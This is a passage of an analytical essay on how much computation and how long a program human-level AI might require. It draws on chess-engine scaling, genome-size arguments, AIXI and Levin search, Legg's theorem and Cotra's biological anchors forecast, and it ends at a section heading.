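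Cannell's better argument concerns software. Neural circuits have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, and separate lineages reached similar general solutions. Human researchers then reached them again, so he thinks a design that is many orders of magnitude better is unlikely to exist. He says he has found room for "perhaps a few OOM improvement here or there" (OOM means orders of magnitude), but that reaching a powerful AGI at all would probably use up much of it. He compares this to video games, where programmers took only a few years to get nearly all the performance out of each new machine, and where no amount of clever engineering would make Unreal Engine 5, a modern system for building games, run on a 1970s Atari console.

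The Atari comparison depends on Unreal Engine having to draw a certain number of pixels, and we know of no equivalent requirement for thinking. Separate lineages may also have reached similar solutions because they all had to be built from cells. And Cannell is mainly arguing against an AI improving itself by many orders of magnitude in days, while Yudkowsky allowed people a hundred to a thousand years. But if Cannell is right about the total and "a few" orders of magnitude means three, the requirement falls from 10^14 to 10^11 FLOP/s, which is still a thousand times more than a 1995 home computer could manage.

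### How much have better algorithms saved in chess?

Chess programs are one of the few cases where people can measure this kind of reduction in computation. Players have Elo ratings, and someone whose rating is 400 higher than their opponent's can expect to score about ten times as many points. Kasparov was rated about 2850 when he lost to Deep Blue in 1997.

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) played Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, against slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older programs. He estimated that it would reach Kasparov's level on a 486 home computer from 1994, which performed about 70 million instructions per second. Deep Blue had used 480 purpose-built chess chips. Hippke's result undermines Moravec's use of chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. If a 486 is enough, the efficiency of Kasparov's brain at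 chess was closer to one in a million than to Moravec's one in thirty.

A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke used measurements of Stockfish's speed on real old PCs to revise the date from 1994 to 1997. PC programs themselves didn't play that well until about 2006, so better algorithms were equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress. He warns that his figures for older machines could be off by a factor of a few. The date also depends on how long the program gets for each move. By his numbers, a 386 from 1989 that took three minutes per move would already have a rating near 3000.

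He also measured how quickly Stockfish 8 gets worse as it searches fewer positions. In this selection from his results, each row has a sixteenth of the computation of the row above:

| Positions searched per move | Elo rating | Points lost from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | – |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 899 |

Removing most of a chess program's computation hardly weakens its play when it has a lot to begin with, but when it has little, the same cut can lower it from grandmaster to club level. Hippke suspects that nobody tunes programs for such small searches, so a specialised program might do better, but he doubts that better algorithms will ever reduce the computation needed on these old machines by more than a factor of 1,000.

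A new chess program may need less computation than an old one to play equally well, or it may make good use of extra computation that the old one would waste. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment to separate these two kinds of improvement by running new programs on old hardware and old programs on new hardware.

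He later gave his own reading of Hippke's graphs in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The program Fritz won the world computer chess championship in 1995. Stockfish 8 could have won it with about a fiftieth of the computation. With modern hardware, the computing needed to win would have cost less than a thousandth as much. By this measure, hardware progress mattered far more than software progress. But if the goal is to play as well as programs did in 2015, software looks more important, because the old algorithms basically can't play that well however much hardware they run on.

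Hippke tried the other half of the experiment in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. He started with Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 of its games against a modern Stockfish, so he couldn't measure the gap. He then found that the 2013 version of Stockfish needed about 32 times as much computation to match the 2021 version in fast games. The later version uses a small neural network to judge positions, so some of the 32-fold difference came from computation its developers had already done to train it. Christiano had picked Stockfish 8 for his comparison to avoid this problem.

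The researcher Mark Xu suggests why the computation saved by better algorithms depends so much on the level of play. He thinks more computation helps each algorithm a lot within a certain range, but little beyond it. New algorithms may save only a modest amount within the old range, but they keep improving well past it. In an extreme case, a commenter on Christiano's post reports that the Go program KataGo can reach a strong amateur rank on a single processor core with almost no looking ahead, while older Go programs couldn't reach that rank on large computing clusters. So the measured saving can be 50-fold, 32-fold or practically unlimited, depending on the level of play.

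### Does the chess result apply to thinking in general?

A modern chess program needs about a fiftieth as much computation as a 1995 program, and perhaps a millionth as much as Kasparov's brain. The second comparison is closer to Christiano's crow example because it compares a specialised design with a brain that evolved for other things.

Cannell thinks the evidence from chess and Go is misleading. The games are so simple that a tiny program can predict everything that happens in them, so most of a large brain is wasted on them. The real world is vastly more complicated, and he sees no limit to how much a larger network helps there. One reader objected that AI systems also beat people at *Dota 2*, a team video game far more complicated than chess or Go, and asked how complicated a task has to be before the advantage disappears. Cannell's model doesn't give a figure, but he is right that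 most of the computation saved in chess comes from leaving out everything except chess. A general intelligence has to cope with problems that its designers didn't anticipate.

The 50-fold saving has a different weakness, which is that it comes from chess. Another commenter on Christiano's post argued that we can measure progress in chess neatly because it has been unusually slow and steady, and that in some other fields a single paper has cut the required computation by 20 orders of magnitude. If thinking is like those fields, the saving could be far more than 50-fold.

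Diminishing returns, at least, are common outside chess. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022), a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, found that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the improvement in these fields. Each step of improvement required multiplying the computing power rather than adding a fixed amount.

Nobody knows whether the brain has as much room for improvement as a 1995 chess program had. If it does, the same 50-fold saving would reduce 10^14 FLOP/s to 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

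### Limits from speed and memory

No matter how good its algorithm is, a machine has to take in information and store some of it. A modest video feed of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames per second contains about 9.2 million pixels per second. Performing just three operations on each pixel takes about 28 million operations per second. A 12.5-megahertz 286 has only 12.5 million clock cycles per second, and most of its instructions take more than one cycle. Byrnes cites this objection to Yudkowsky's claim about the 286.

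Blind people think as well as sighted people, so the objection rules out only a 286 that sees as well as a person. A mind could also manage with worse eyesight. At 64 by 64 pixels and five frames per second, the chip would have about 600 cycles for each pixel in each frame, which would have to cover both vision and thinking.

Memory is a more serious problem. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes. Byrnes's original estimate of what an adult knows is over 600 times larger than that, and his revised estimate is over 6,000 times larger. He suspects that the world is too complicated for human-level competence to fit in 16 megabytes. A hard disk could hold more, but the processor would have to keep swapping data in and out of memory.

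Programs can sometimes use less memory by doing more computation, just as someone who hasn't memorised that 7 × 8 = 56 can add up seven eights. Chess programs do the reverse with endgame tables, which list the result of every position with only a few pieces left. The tables for up to seven pieces need 140 terabytes, and Hippke reports that they add about 50 Elo points. A computer four to eight times as fast would add about as much near the top of Stockfish 8's range.

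A 286 is poorly suited to this trade because it is also very slow. And some knowledge can't be recomputed at any speed. A mind can work out 7 × 8 again, but if it forgets a friend's phone number or which local mushrooms are poisonous, it has to look up the answer or find out again.

A modern graphics card has more memory, but reading it takes time. Cannell points out that chips of around 2022 could perform up to 10^15 low-precision operations per second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes per second from memory, whereas the brain computes in the synapses that hold the information. Byrnes thinks 10^12 bytes per second is plenty. At that speed, an RTX 4090 could read through 10 gigabytes a hundred times per second, or his revised figure of 100 gigabytes ten times per second.

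Byrnes also doubts that a mind needs to read everything it knows for each thought. He imagines Alice showing Bob a painting that resembles a silly drawing she once made of him. Bob doesn't see the connection until she mentions the drawing, but then sees it immediately. If Bob's brain had been checking every memory against the painting, he wouldn't have needed the hint. So most memories are probably dormant most of the time, and a machine might need much less memory traffic than its total storage suggests.

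### What complexity theory rules out

Some people argue that intelligence must require a lot of computation for mathematical reasons. Computational complexity theory studies how quickly the work required to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the goal is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Every known method that always finds the shortest route can take time that grows exponentially with the number of cities. The writer Ramez Naam makes a similar point about chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, yet simulating molecules accurately is still hard. He thinks designing a more intelligent mind is probably this kind of problem.

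In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern replies that these results usually concern a method that must find the exact best answer in every case, including the worst. Useful work rarely requires that. People have exactly solved travelling salesman problems with as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible, which is close enough for delivery companies. A program can also specialise in the cases that actually come up, or accept a small chance of error. Chess and Go are computationally hard in the same theoretical sense, yet computers beat the best humans at both.

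Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors, such as hardware speed and code quality. It puts two programs in the same class even if one takes a million times as long as the other on every input. A brain and a 1995 home computer differ in computing power by that same factor of a million. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, argues that to take over the world, robots would need only better rules of thumb than ours, not quick solutions to every hard problem. Human brains presumably face the same mathematical limits as computers and are intelligent anyway.

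So complexity theory doesn't set a minimum amount of computation for human-level intelligence, but it doesn't show that a design needing little computation exists either. The work also still grows steeply as problems get larger. If it doubles with each additional city, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more cities in the same time. A program that could think on a 286 would face the same growth, and it would run out of computing power on much smaller problems than the same program running on a supercomputer.

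## Is there a short algorithm at the core of intelligence, and would that make it cheap?

People who expect a small computer to be enough for human-level thought often expect the program to be short too. They think intelligence has a core algorithm, a fairly simple learning procedure through which a mind acquires nearly all its other abilities. Byrnes thinks such a core exists but that nobody has found it yet.

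The usual case for a short algorithm comes from biology. The human genome is small, so the design of the brain can't take very long to write down. The cortex looks much the same all over, which suggests one procedure repeated many times. Few genetic changes separate humans from chimpanzees, so evolution can't have added much. And humans went on to develop farming and rocketry without any redesign of the brain. All of this is roughly true, but it is evidence about the length of the algorithm, and a short algorithm can still need a lot of computation.

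### How much design fits in a genome?

The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 base pairs. Each is one of four possible letters, so it takes two bits to record:

- 3 × 10^9 base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits
- 6 × 10^9 bits ÷ 8 = 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, or 750 megabytes

The human genome holds slightly more data than a CD, and about a thousandth as much as GPT-3's parameters. It also has to cover the liver, the immune system and the rest of the body. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that the part that codes for the brain is about one megabyte. That figure is very uncertain, because DNA that doesn't code for protein can still control when genes switch on, and biologists disagree about how much of it matters.

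A wiring diagram of the brain wouldn't fit in the genome. Picking out one neuron from 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so listing where each of 10^14 synapses leads would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, estimated the ratio at a million. He concluded that the genome specifies processes that begin with a lot of randomness and then organise themselves as the person encounters the world.

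The essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* adds that a genome can specify every connection in a brain of a thousand neurons or fewer. For a larger brain, the genome can only describe a type of module and how to repeat it. The first visual area of the human cortex has about 200 million neurons, but it may need no more genetic instructions than a much smaller area.

So 750 megabytes is a firm upper limit on the genetic instructions for a newborn's brain, but not a very low one. At 40 characters per line, 750 megabytes of source code would be about 19 million lines, and even one megabyte would be 25,000. A program of that length could contain many separate ideas.

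The length of a description also depends on the language it's written in. A cell doesn't need instructions for folding a protein, because chemistry makes the protein fold. A programmer who wanted to run the genome on a computer would have to add the chemistry, or work out what it achieves and program that directly. Another reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objected similarly that machinery in the cell and the womb builds parts of the algorithm. Byrnes replied that the genome specifies that machinery too. This is a good answer about the womb, but the genome doesn't specify the laws of chemistry. Those laws may also be short to write down, which would keep the whole description short, but simulating a growing brain molecule by molecule would take an enormous amount of computation.

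### Is the cortex one algorithm repeated?

Byrnes describes the human cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with six or so layers of cells. He thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, starting from random connections. The idea goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who noticed how uniform the cortex is.

Some of the best evidence comes from a 2000 experiment on ferrets, described in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. Sharma and colleagues redirected nerve fibres from the eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. Cells there began to detect edges, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the region became able to process vision, though not as well as a normal visual cortex. Similarly, some blind people find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes largely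 in cortex that sighted people use for seeing.

The opposing view, popularised by the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, is that the mind is a "crowded zoo" of specialised programs, each of which evolved for a job such as recognising faces or avoiding predators. Anatomists find the same areas of cortex in the same places doing the same things in every human brain, which supports this view. But a uniform cortex could also produce this pattern, because the optic nerve's signals always reach the cortex in the same place, so vision would always develop there. The ferrets show that vision can develop elsewhere when the signals are rerouted.

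Another argument in the essay is weaker. Researchers have found that many different learning algorithms develop edge detectors like those in the cortex when trained on suitable images, so we can't infer from the cortex's edge detectors which algorithm it uses, or whether it uses only one. The essay nevertheless presents this finding as proof that the cortex has a single learning algorithm.

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that most animal behaviour comes from genes rather than learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth and a spider can hunt without practice, which leaves little time for learning from experience. Zador agrees that the genome is far too small to hold a wiring diagram of the brain. He calls this the "genomic bottleneck", and thinks evolution has therefore compressed useful circuits into a small set of wiring rules. These rules would contain many innate abilities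 as well as a way of learning.

If Zador is right, running the cortex's learning rule on a randomly connected network would still leave out much of what makes a brain learn so quickly. More training could make up for this, but it would take more computation. Supporters of a universal learning algorithm also accept some innate structure, including a reward system, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits. They disagree with Zador about how much innate structure there is and how much it matters for abstract thought, and the evidence from ferrets and colts doesn't settle the disagreement.

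Parts of the brain outside the cortex also learn. An animal can learn to blink when it hears a tone that comes just before a puff of air to the eye. A participant in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that this depends on the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. If there is a gap between the tone and the puff, the animal also needs its hippocampus and part of its frontal cortex. Learned fear depends on the amygdala. Another participant, who had built models of the basal ganglia, suspected that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does and that today's AI mostly lacks an equivalent of the structures beneath the cortex. In that case there would be several core algorithms, though each could still be short.

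### What did evolution add to the chimpanzee?

Humans and chimpanzees shared a common ancestor about six or seven million years ago. Their genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, and roughly half of those changes happened in the human lineage. At two bits each, the new letters come to about 4 megabytes, and most of them probably do nothing to the brain. Some longer insertions and deletions also separate the two species, but whatever made humans so much more capable must have a fairly short description.

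This could mean that evolution added the core algorithm after the split. Or the core could be much older, and humans have more brain to run it on. One of Byrnes's readers suggested that even rats may have all the fundamental ideas. Getting from a rat's brain to a human's would still have taken many genetic changes, such as those needed to grow extra blood vessels and prevent brain cancer. A programmer could get the same result by changing one number and buying more graphics cards.

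An old core algorithm fits the uniformity of the cortex better than a recent one, because other mammals have a layered cortex too. But an old core makes it harder to argue that intelligence takes little computation. Rats can't do science, so if they have the core algorithm, it isn't enough for science. The rest has to come from more neurons or from what those neurons learn, including what people learn from one another, and both require computation and memory.

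The history of farming and rockets shows that one brain design can learn almost anything, but not how much else the brain needs in order to learn. Another critic of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that a brain is useless for science without many years of upbringing, and knew of no brilliant people who had grown up without human contact. Byrnes replied that children can create things nobody has taught them. Deaf children in Nicaragua, with no grammatical language around them, together invented what is now known as Nicaraguan Sign Language.

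The example is striking, but it is awkward evidence for a general learning algorithm. Linguists who believe humans have an innate faculty for language cite the same children, because the grammar didn't come from adults. The children may have used a general ability to invent things, or something that evolution built specifically for language.

### If it is short, why has nobody found it?

Byrnes admits that technologies with enormous profit potential rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, though he offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. He also compares the core algorithm to a mathematical proof, which can be elegant and still take decades to find. For example, researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others provided a simple framework.

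These examples show that a short answer can be hard to find. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes the same point against Byrnes. He thinks that much of what makes modern language models work would fit in a 30-page guide, but that it still took many years of research to work out, so he sees no reason why a simple core should lead quickly to a finished system. He also thinks the brain is far more complicated than a language model. Byrnes replies that people overstate the brain's complexity, since much of it has nothing to do with thinking. For example, an AGI doesn't need the circuitry that determines which muscles to contract in order to vomit.

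A different objection is that evolution makes small changes and keeps those that help, so it couldn't have built an algorithm whose parts were all useless until the last one was in place. Another reader therefore imagined the brain's method as perhaps 20 separate innovations, each useful and each hard to discover. Researchers who had only some of them might build an AGI that was incredibly expensive to run. The core could still be short, since 20 innovations could fit in a short book, but running costs could start high and fall slowly as researchers found the rest.

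The reply to this compared the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed steam engines gradually, and every crude early version worked. But someone who copies a modern engine part by part may find that it doesn't run until they add the last part. In the same way, each step in the evolution of the brain could have been useful even if a half-finished copy of a modern brain would be useless. This supports Byrnes's argument if researchers reach AGI by copying the brain, but much less if they reach it by improving systems that already work.

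People may already have found the core. One critic noted that several very different types of neural network now perform about as well as transformers on language, but not much better, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from scale. The critic suspected that people reject deep learning as the simple core because they imagine the brain's unknown method must be neater. Someone else replied that all of these networks may share a limit that the brain doesn't have. If the critic is right, the core of intelligence is short and well known, but companies still use data centres full of chips to get the most out of it.

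### What does the core have to work with?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a few big ideas account for much of any ability. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) discusses the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools and use those to build better tools still. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson doubts that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He thinks useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

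Hanson similarly thinks that intelligence is mostly a large stock of separate pieces of knowledge and skill, and that the general architecture matters much less. He has even defended Cyc, a project whose staff spent decades entering common-sense knowledge by hand.

Engelbart's tools couldn't learn, however. A short learning algorithm might collect thousands of small insights by itself, so intelligence could have a simple core even if Hanson is right about what a finished mind contains. But the mind would need computation to acquire that content and memory to store it. Byrnes estimates that an adult knows 10 to 100 gigabytes, about 13 to 130 times the size of the genome, so by his figures most of a finished mind's description is learned.

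Thane Ruthenis is more sympathetic to the idea of a core. In the essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis argues that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, and compares this with Turing-completeness, a machine's ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Very simple machines can have this ability, but a machine that falls just short of it can't do everything the others can. Ruthenis thinks people have a similar ability to form new concepts and reason with them in any field. For example, someone who forgot everything about noughts and crosses and then heard the rules again could see that the centre square is a good place to start without playing a practice game.

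But Ruthenis thinks this algorithm is only useful to a mind that already has a complicated model of the world and many rules of thumb. On simple problems, specialised methods need less computation. He wouldn't expect the small neural networks of the mid-1990s to have learned a general algorithm, because they were far too simple to benefit from one. Even after a system acquires the algorithm, it may devote little computation to it at first. Humans with modern brains, for example, lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before they built civilisations.

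If Ruthenis is right, a short core algorithm isn't enough to make a small machine intelligent. A 286 probably couldn't hold a large enough model of the world for the algorithm to be worth running. He doesn't say how much computation is needed, so we can't tell from his argument whether one gaming card is enough.

One reader used the comparison with Turing-completeness against Ruthenis. Computers have been Turing-complete for decades, and nearly all the progress since then has come from more memory and better programs. The reader thought minds could be similar, with many animals sharing the general algorithm but having less useful knowledge for it to work with. Ruthenis granted that animals might have the algorithm. But if they do, having it can't explain why people build rockets and crows don't.

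Turing-completeness also has nothing to do with speed. As *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* notes, an Intel 486 is still a general-purpose computer even though some calculations would take it longer than a human lifetime.

### The shortest recipes for intelligence

Mathematicians have some very short descriptions of general intelligence. The best-known one starts with Solomonoff induction, a prediction method Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It considers every possible computer program and discards those whose output doesn't match the data so far. It then combines the remaining programs' predictions of what comes next, halving a program's weight for each additional bit of length.

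Suppose only two programs match the data. One is 10 bits long and predicts a 0, and the other is 13 bits long and predicts a 1. The method gives them weights of 1/2^10 and 1/2^13, so the shorter program counts eight times as much, and the probability that the next digit is 0 is 8/9. If some program generates the data, the total error over all predictions stays below a limit that depends on that program's length, no matter how long the sequence continues.

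In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended this to an agent that chooses actions, which he called AIXI. AIXI uses every program that fits its past experience to predict the rewards that would follow each possible action, assuming it acts as well as possible afterwards. It averages these predictions, giving more weight to shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest average. Hutter wrote this as one equation.

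No computer can run AIXI. It would have to consider infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell whether a program that hasn't produced output yet ever will. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes AIXI as "dumb as a rock in any practical sense".

Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs up to *l* bits long and gives each one at most *t* steps per decision. Each program chooses actions and estimates the reward it will earn. AIXItl first runs a long search for proofs that particular programs don't overestimate their reward. At each decision, it then follows the program with the highest estimate among those with such a proof.

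There are about 2^*l* programs of that length, so each decision takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps. If *l* is 3 and *t* is 10, that is 10 × 8 = 80 steps. With 1,000 steps per program, and counting one step as one FLOP, Byrnes's RTX 4090 would need the following times:

| Maximum program length | Number of programs | Steps per decision | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1.0 × 10^6 | 1.0 × 10^9 | 13 microseconds |
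| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 13 seconds |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^21 | about 160 days |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^27 | about 460,000 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1.3 × 10^33 | about 480 billion years |

A hundred bits holds only about 12 characters of ordinary text. The code for a transformer might fit in 64 kilobytes, which is 524,288 bits, and the number of possible programs of that length has more than 157,000 digits.

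### Searching through programs more efficiently

Levin search, published by the mathematician Leonid Levin in 1973, is a less wasteful way to search through programs. It works on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs in rounds and gives shorter programs more time, with a program of *l* bits getting a 1/2^*l* share of each round. The total time doubles each round until some program produces an answer that passes the check.

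Suppose a 3-bit program can solve the problem in 16 steps. It gets one eighth of the steps in each round, so it finishes in the round that has 8 × 16 = 128 steps. The earlier rounds had 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, or 126 in total, so the whole search takes at most 254 steps. In general, finding an *l*-bit program that solves the problem takes about 2^*l* times as long as running it.

This multiplier doesn't grow with the problem. If the best program is 10 bits long, Levin search takes about 1,000 times as long as that program, whether the program needs a thousand steps or a billion. In theory, Levin search is therefore optimal up to a constant factor. But for a 100-bit program, that constant is about 10^30, which makes the method useless for all but the shortest programs.

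AIXItl and Levin search have such short descriptions because they find good programs by brute force alone. Like the chess program that tries every possible game, they need a huge amount of computation as a result. A practical learning system has more built-in assumptions about which patterns are likely, so it can ignore nearly all of the possibilities.

A short algorithm can be fast. The standard way to train a neural network is to adjust each connection slightly in the direction that reduces the error, which takes few lines of code and runs quickly on ordinary chips. Byrnes fears that the brain's core algorithm is also of this kind. He may be right, but he can't infer it from the size of the genome, because AIXI, which is uncomputable, would fit in the genome many times over.

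### How simple can a powerful predictor be?

In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved that no method computers can run is both as simple and as powerful as Solomonoff induction.

Legg considered programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict each next digit. A predictor has learned a sequence if, from some point on, it always gets the next digit right. For any such predictor, a simple procedure produces a sequence it will never learn. At each step, the procedure runs the predictor and writes down the opposite of the predicted digit.

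Suppose a predictor guesses 0 at first and afterwards guesses that the last digit will repeat, and we build a sequence by always choosing the digit it doesn't guess. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0, and after that it guesses 0, so the next digit is 1. The result is 101010, repeating forever. The predictor gets every digit wrong, even though a child could learn the sequence.

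For any predictor, a program can generate a sequence that the predictor fails to learn by running the predictor and reversing each of its guesses. This program is barely longer than the predictor, so no predictor can learn every sequence that programs slightly longer than itself can generate. To learn every sequence with a description of up to *n* bits, a predictor must itself be about *n* bits long or longer.

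Legg also showed that predictors of about this length exist, but a predictor can be this long and still be too slow to use. His example runs all programs of up to *n* bits, and most of its length is a single enormous number, the count of those programs that produce digits forever. He also proved that if *n* is large enough, mathematicians working from any fixed set of axioms can't prove that a particular predictor is this powerful, even if it is.

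Legg's result rules out a tiny program that is guaranteed to learn everything, but the brain could still have a short core algorithm, because people don't learn everything either. For example, a few lines of code can generate digits that look random, and nobody could learn to predict them by watching. Events also aren't usually chosen to contradict our predictions, although a good poker player might try to do this. A brain only has to cope with the kinds of patterns that occur in the world, and a much simpler learner may be enough for those.

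The genome's 6 billion bits also leave room for quite a complicated predictor, so the theorem doesn't conflict with what we know about the size of the brain's design. The theorem may give some support to Zador, since a learner that copes with more kinds of patterns may need more built in. But Legg's limit concerns only the predictor's length, and two predictors of the same length could differ by any number of orders of magnitude in how much computation they need.

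## How much computation does it take to produce an intelligent mind?

A newborn becomes a competent adult using the computation of one brain over a few decades. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the newborn's brain. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated the computation in both processes, and her estimates differ by 17 orders of magnitude.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, took 10^15 FLOP/s as her figure for the brain. She allowed 32 years, or about a billion seconds, for an intelligent person to get from infancy to peak productivity:

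- 10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

If the brain performs 10^14 FLOP/s, as Byrnes estimates, it performs about 10^23 FLOP in its first 32 years. Companies could already afford this much computation in 2020. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, at a cost of around a million dollars. It still couldn't do most of what a 32-year-old can, so either a mind takes much more than a lifetime's computation to train, or DeepMind was missing the right algorithm.

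For evolution, Cotra started with the first animals that had neurons, about 600 million years ago, which is roughly 10^16 seconds. She then had to guess how much computation all the nervous systems alive at any moment were doing. About 10^21 nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, are alive today, and she allowed each of them 10,000 FLOP/s:

- 10^21 nematodes × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s
- 10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

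Seven billion human brains together perform nearly as much computation, 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s. But there have been billions of humans for only a tiny fraction of this history, while tiny animals have probably been abundant throughout. So Cotra assumed that our average ancestor did about as much computation as a nematode, and that the population of ancestors was as large as today's nematode population. She says she hasn't investigated these numbers very thoroughly.

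The sum counts only the computation done by animals' neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that it leaves out the environment, which a rerun of evolution on a computer would also have to simulate. Elsewhere in her report, Cotra expects simulating an environment to take much less computation than running the learner in it. That is plausible if simple games can select for intelligence, but not if selecting for it requires simulating a realistic ocean.

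Cotra also gives reasons to think evolution used far more computation than necessary. The number of worms depended on how many their habitat could feed, not on how many were needed for natural selection to work. Luck also often decided which animals bred, so breeding success was a very noisy signal of which genes were better.

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt revised an upper bound based on energy to about 1.8 × 10^40 FLOP. That is less than a fifth of Cotra's figure, but the difference is small compared with a gap of 17 orders of magnitude.

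### How much of the search does a newborn inherit?

The dispute is over how much of what evolution found is built into the newborn brain. If a newborn's brain is a fairly simple learner, programmers could write something similar and would need only enough computation for a childhood's worth of learning. If Zador is right about how much is innate, they would also have to find that innate structure or make up for it with more training.

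Cotra lists some things that babies may get from evolution, such as a rough idea of what faces look like, how languages are structured and how objects move. Byrnes describes a school of thought in which the brain is something like an algorithm trained on millions of lifetimes. A million lifetimes would take 10^30 FLOP. Byrnes mostly rejects this view, and thinks a small team of programmers could find the necessary settings and layout by trial and error.

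By Cotra's figures, evolution performed more than 10^31 FLOP for each of the genome's 6 × 10^9 bits. But the work a search takes depends on what the searcher knows. A thief who knows nothing about a safe with a ten-digit code may have to try ten billion combinations, but may need only a few if he understands the lock.

There is some evidence that AI researchers search for intelligent systems more efficiently than evolution did. Cotra points out that AlphaStar's whole training took less computation than one second of evolution. If researchers searched only as efficiently as evolution, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish. This comparison makes AlphaStar look better than it is, because it plays only one game and began by imitating recordings of human players. But Cotra notes that AI systems have also learned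 to recognise objects and control movement, abilities that animals were under strong pressure to evolve, with vastly less computation than evolution used.

### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra wanted to forecast when someone could afford to train a transformative AI model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, to estimate how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods. She then estimated when that much computation would become affordable.

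The lifetime and evolution estimates are two of the anchors, but she gave them little weight. Three others start from the size of the brain. They assume a neural network that performs 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience, ten times her figure for the brain, and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters. Larger networks need more training examples, and she extrapolated from existing networks to estimate how many this one would need.

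The answer also depends on how long each example lasts. Cotra calls this the effective horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse. If the task is to predict the next word, one word may be enough. If it is to run a company, it could take years. The training computation is then:

- FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

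Her genome anchor, for instance, uses a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (7.5 × 10^8) and examples that last about five years (1.6 × 10^8 seconds). With one example per parameter, the total is 10^16 × 1.6 × 10^8 × 7.5 × 10^8 = 1.2 × 10^33 FLOP. Her fuller calculation gives 3 × 10^33.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, adjusted for less efficient learning | 10^28 | 5% |
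| Brain-sized network, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome-sized set of parameters, examples of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The lifetime figure in the table is 10,000 times larger than the original sum. Cotra raised it a thousandfold, partly because AI systems learn from much more experience than people do. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. The remaining factor of ten comes from ruling out amounts of computation that companies could already afford, since she thought one of them would have trained a transformative model if those amounts were enough.

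That last adjustment makes sense for a forecast based on 2020 methods. It has little bearing on how much computation the best possible method would need. Nobody had used 10^24 FLOP to produce a mind by 2020, but this could be because nobody knew how, which is what Byrnes believes.

To estimate when training would become affordable, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that developers would eventually spend up to 1% of the largest economy's annual output on one training run. According to a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI, she estimated about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and 47% before 2050, with a median of 2052.

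### Do engineers spend computation as evolution did?

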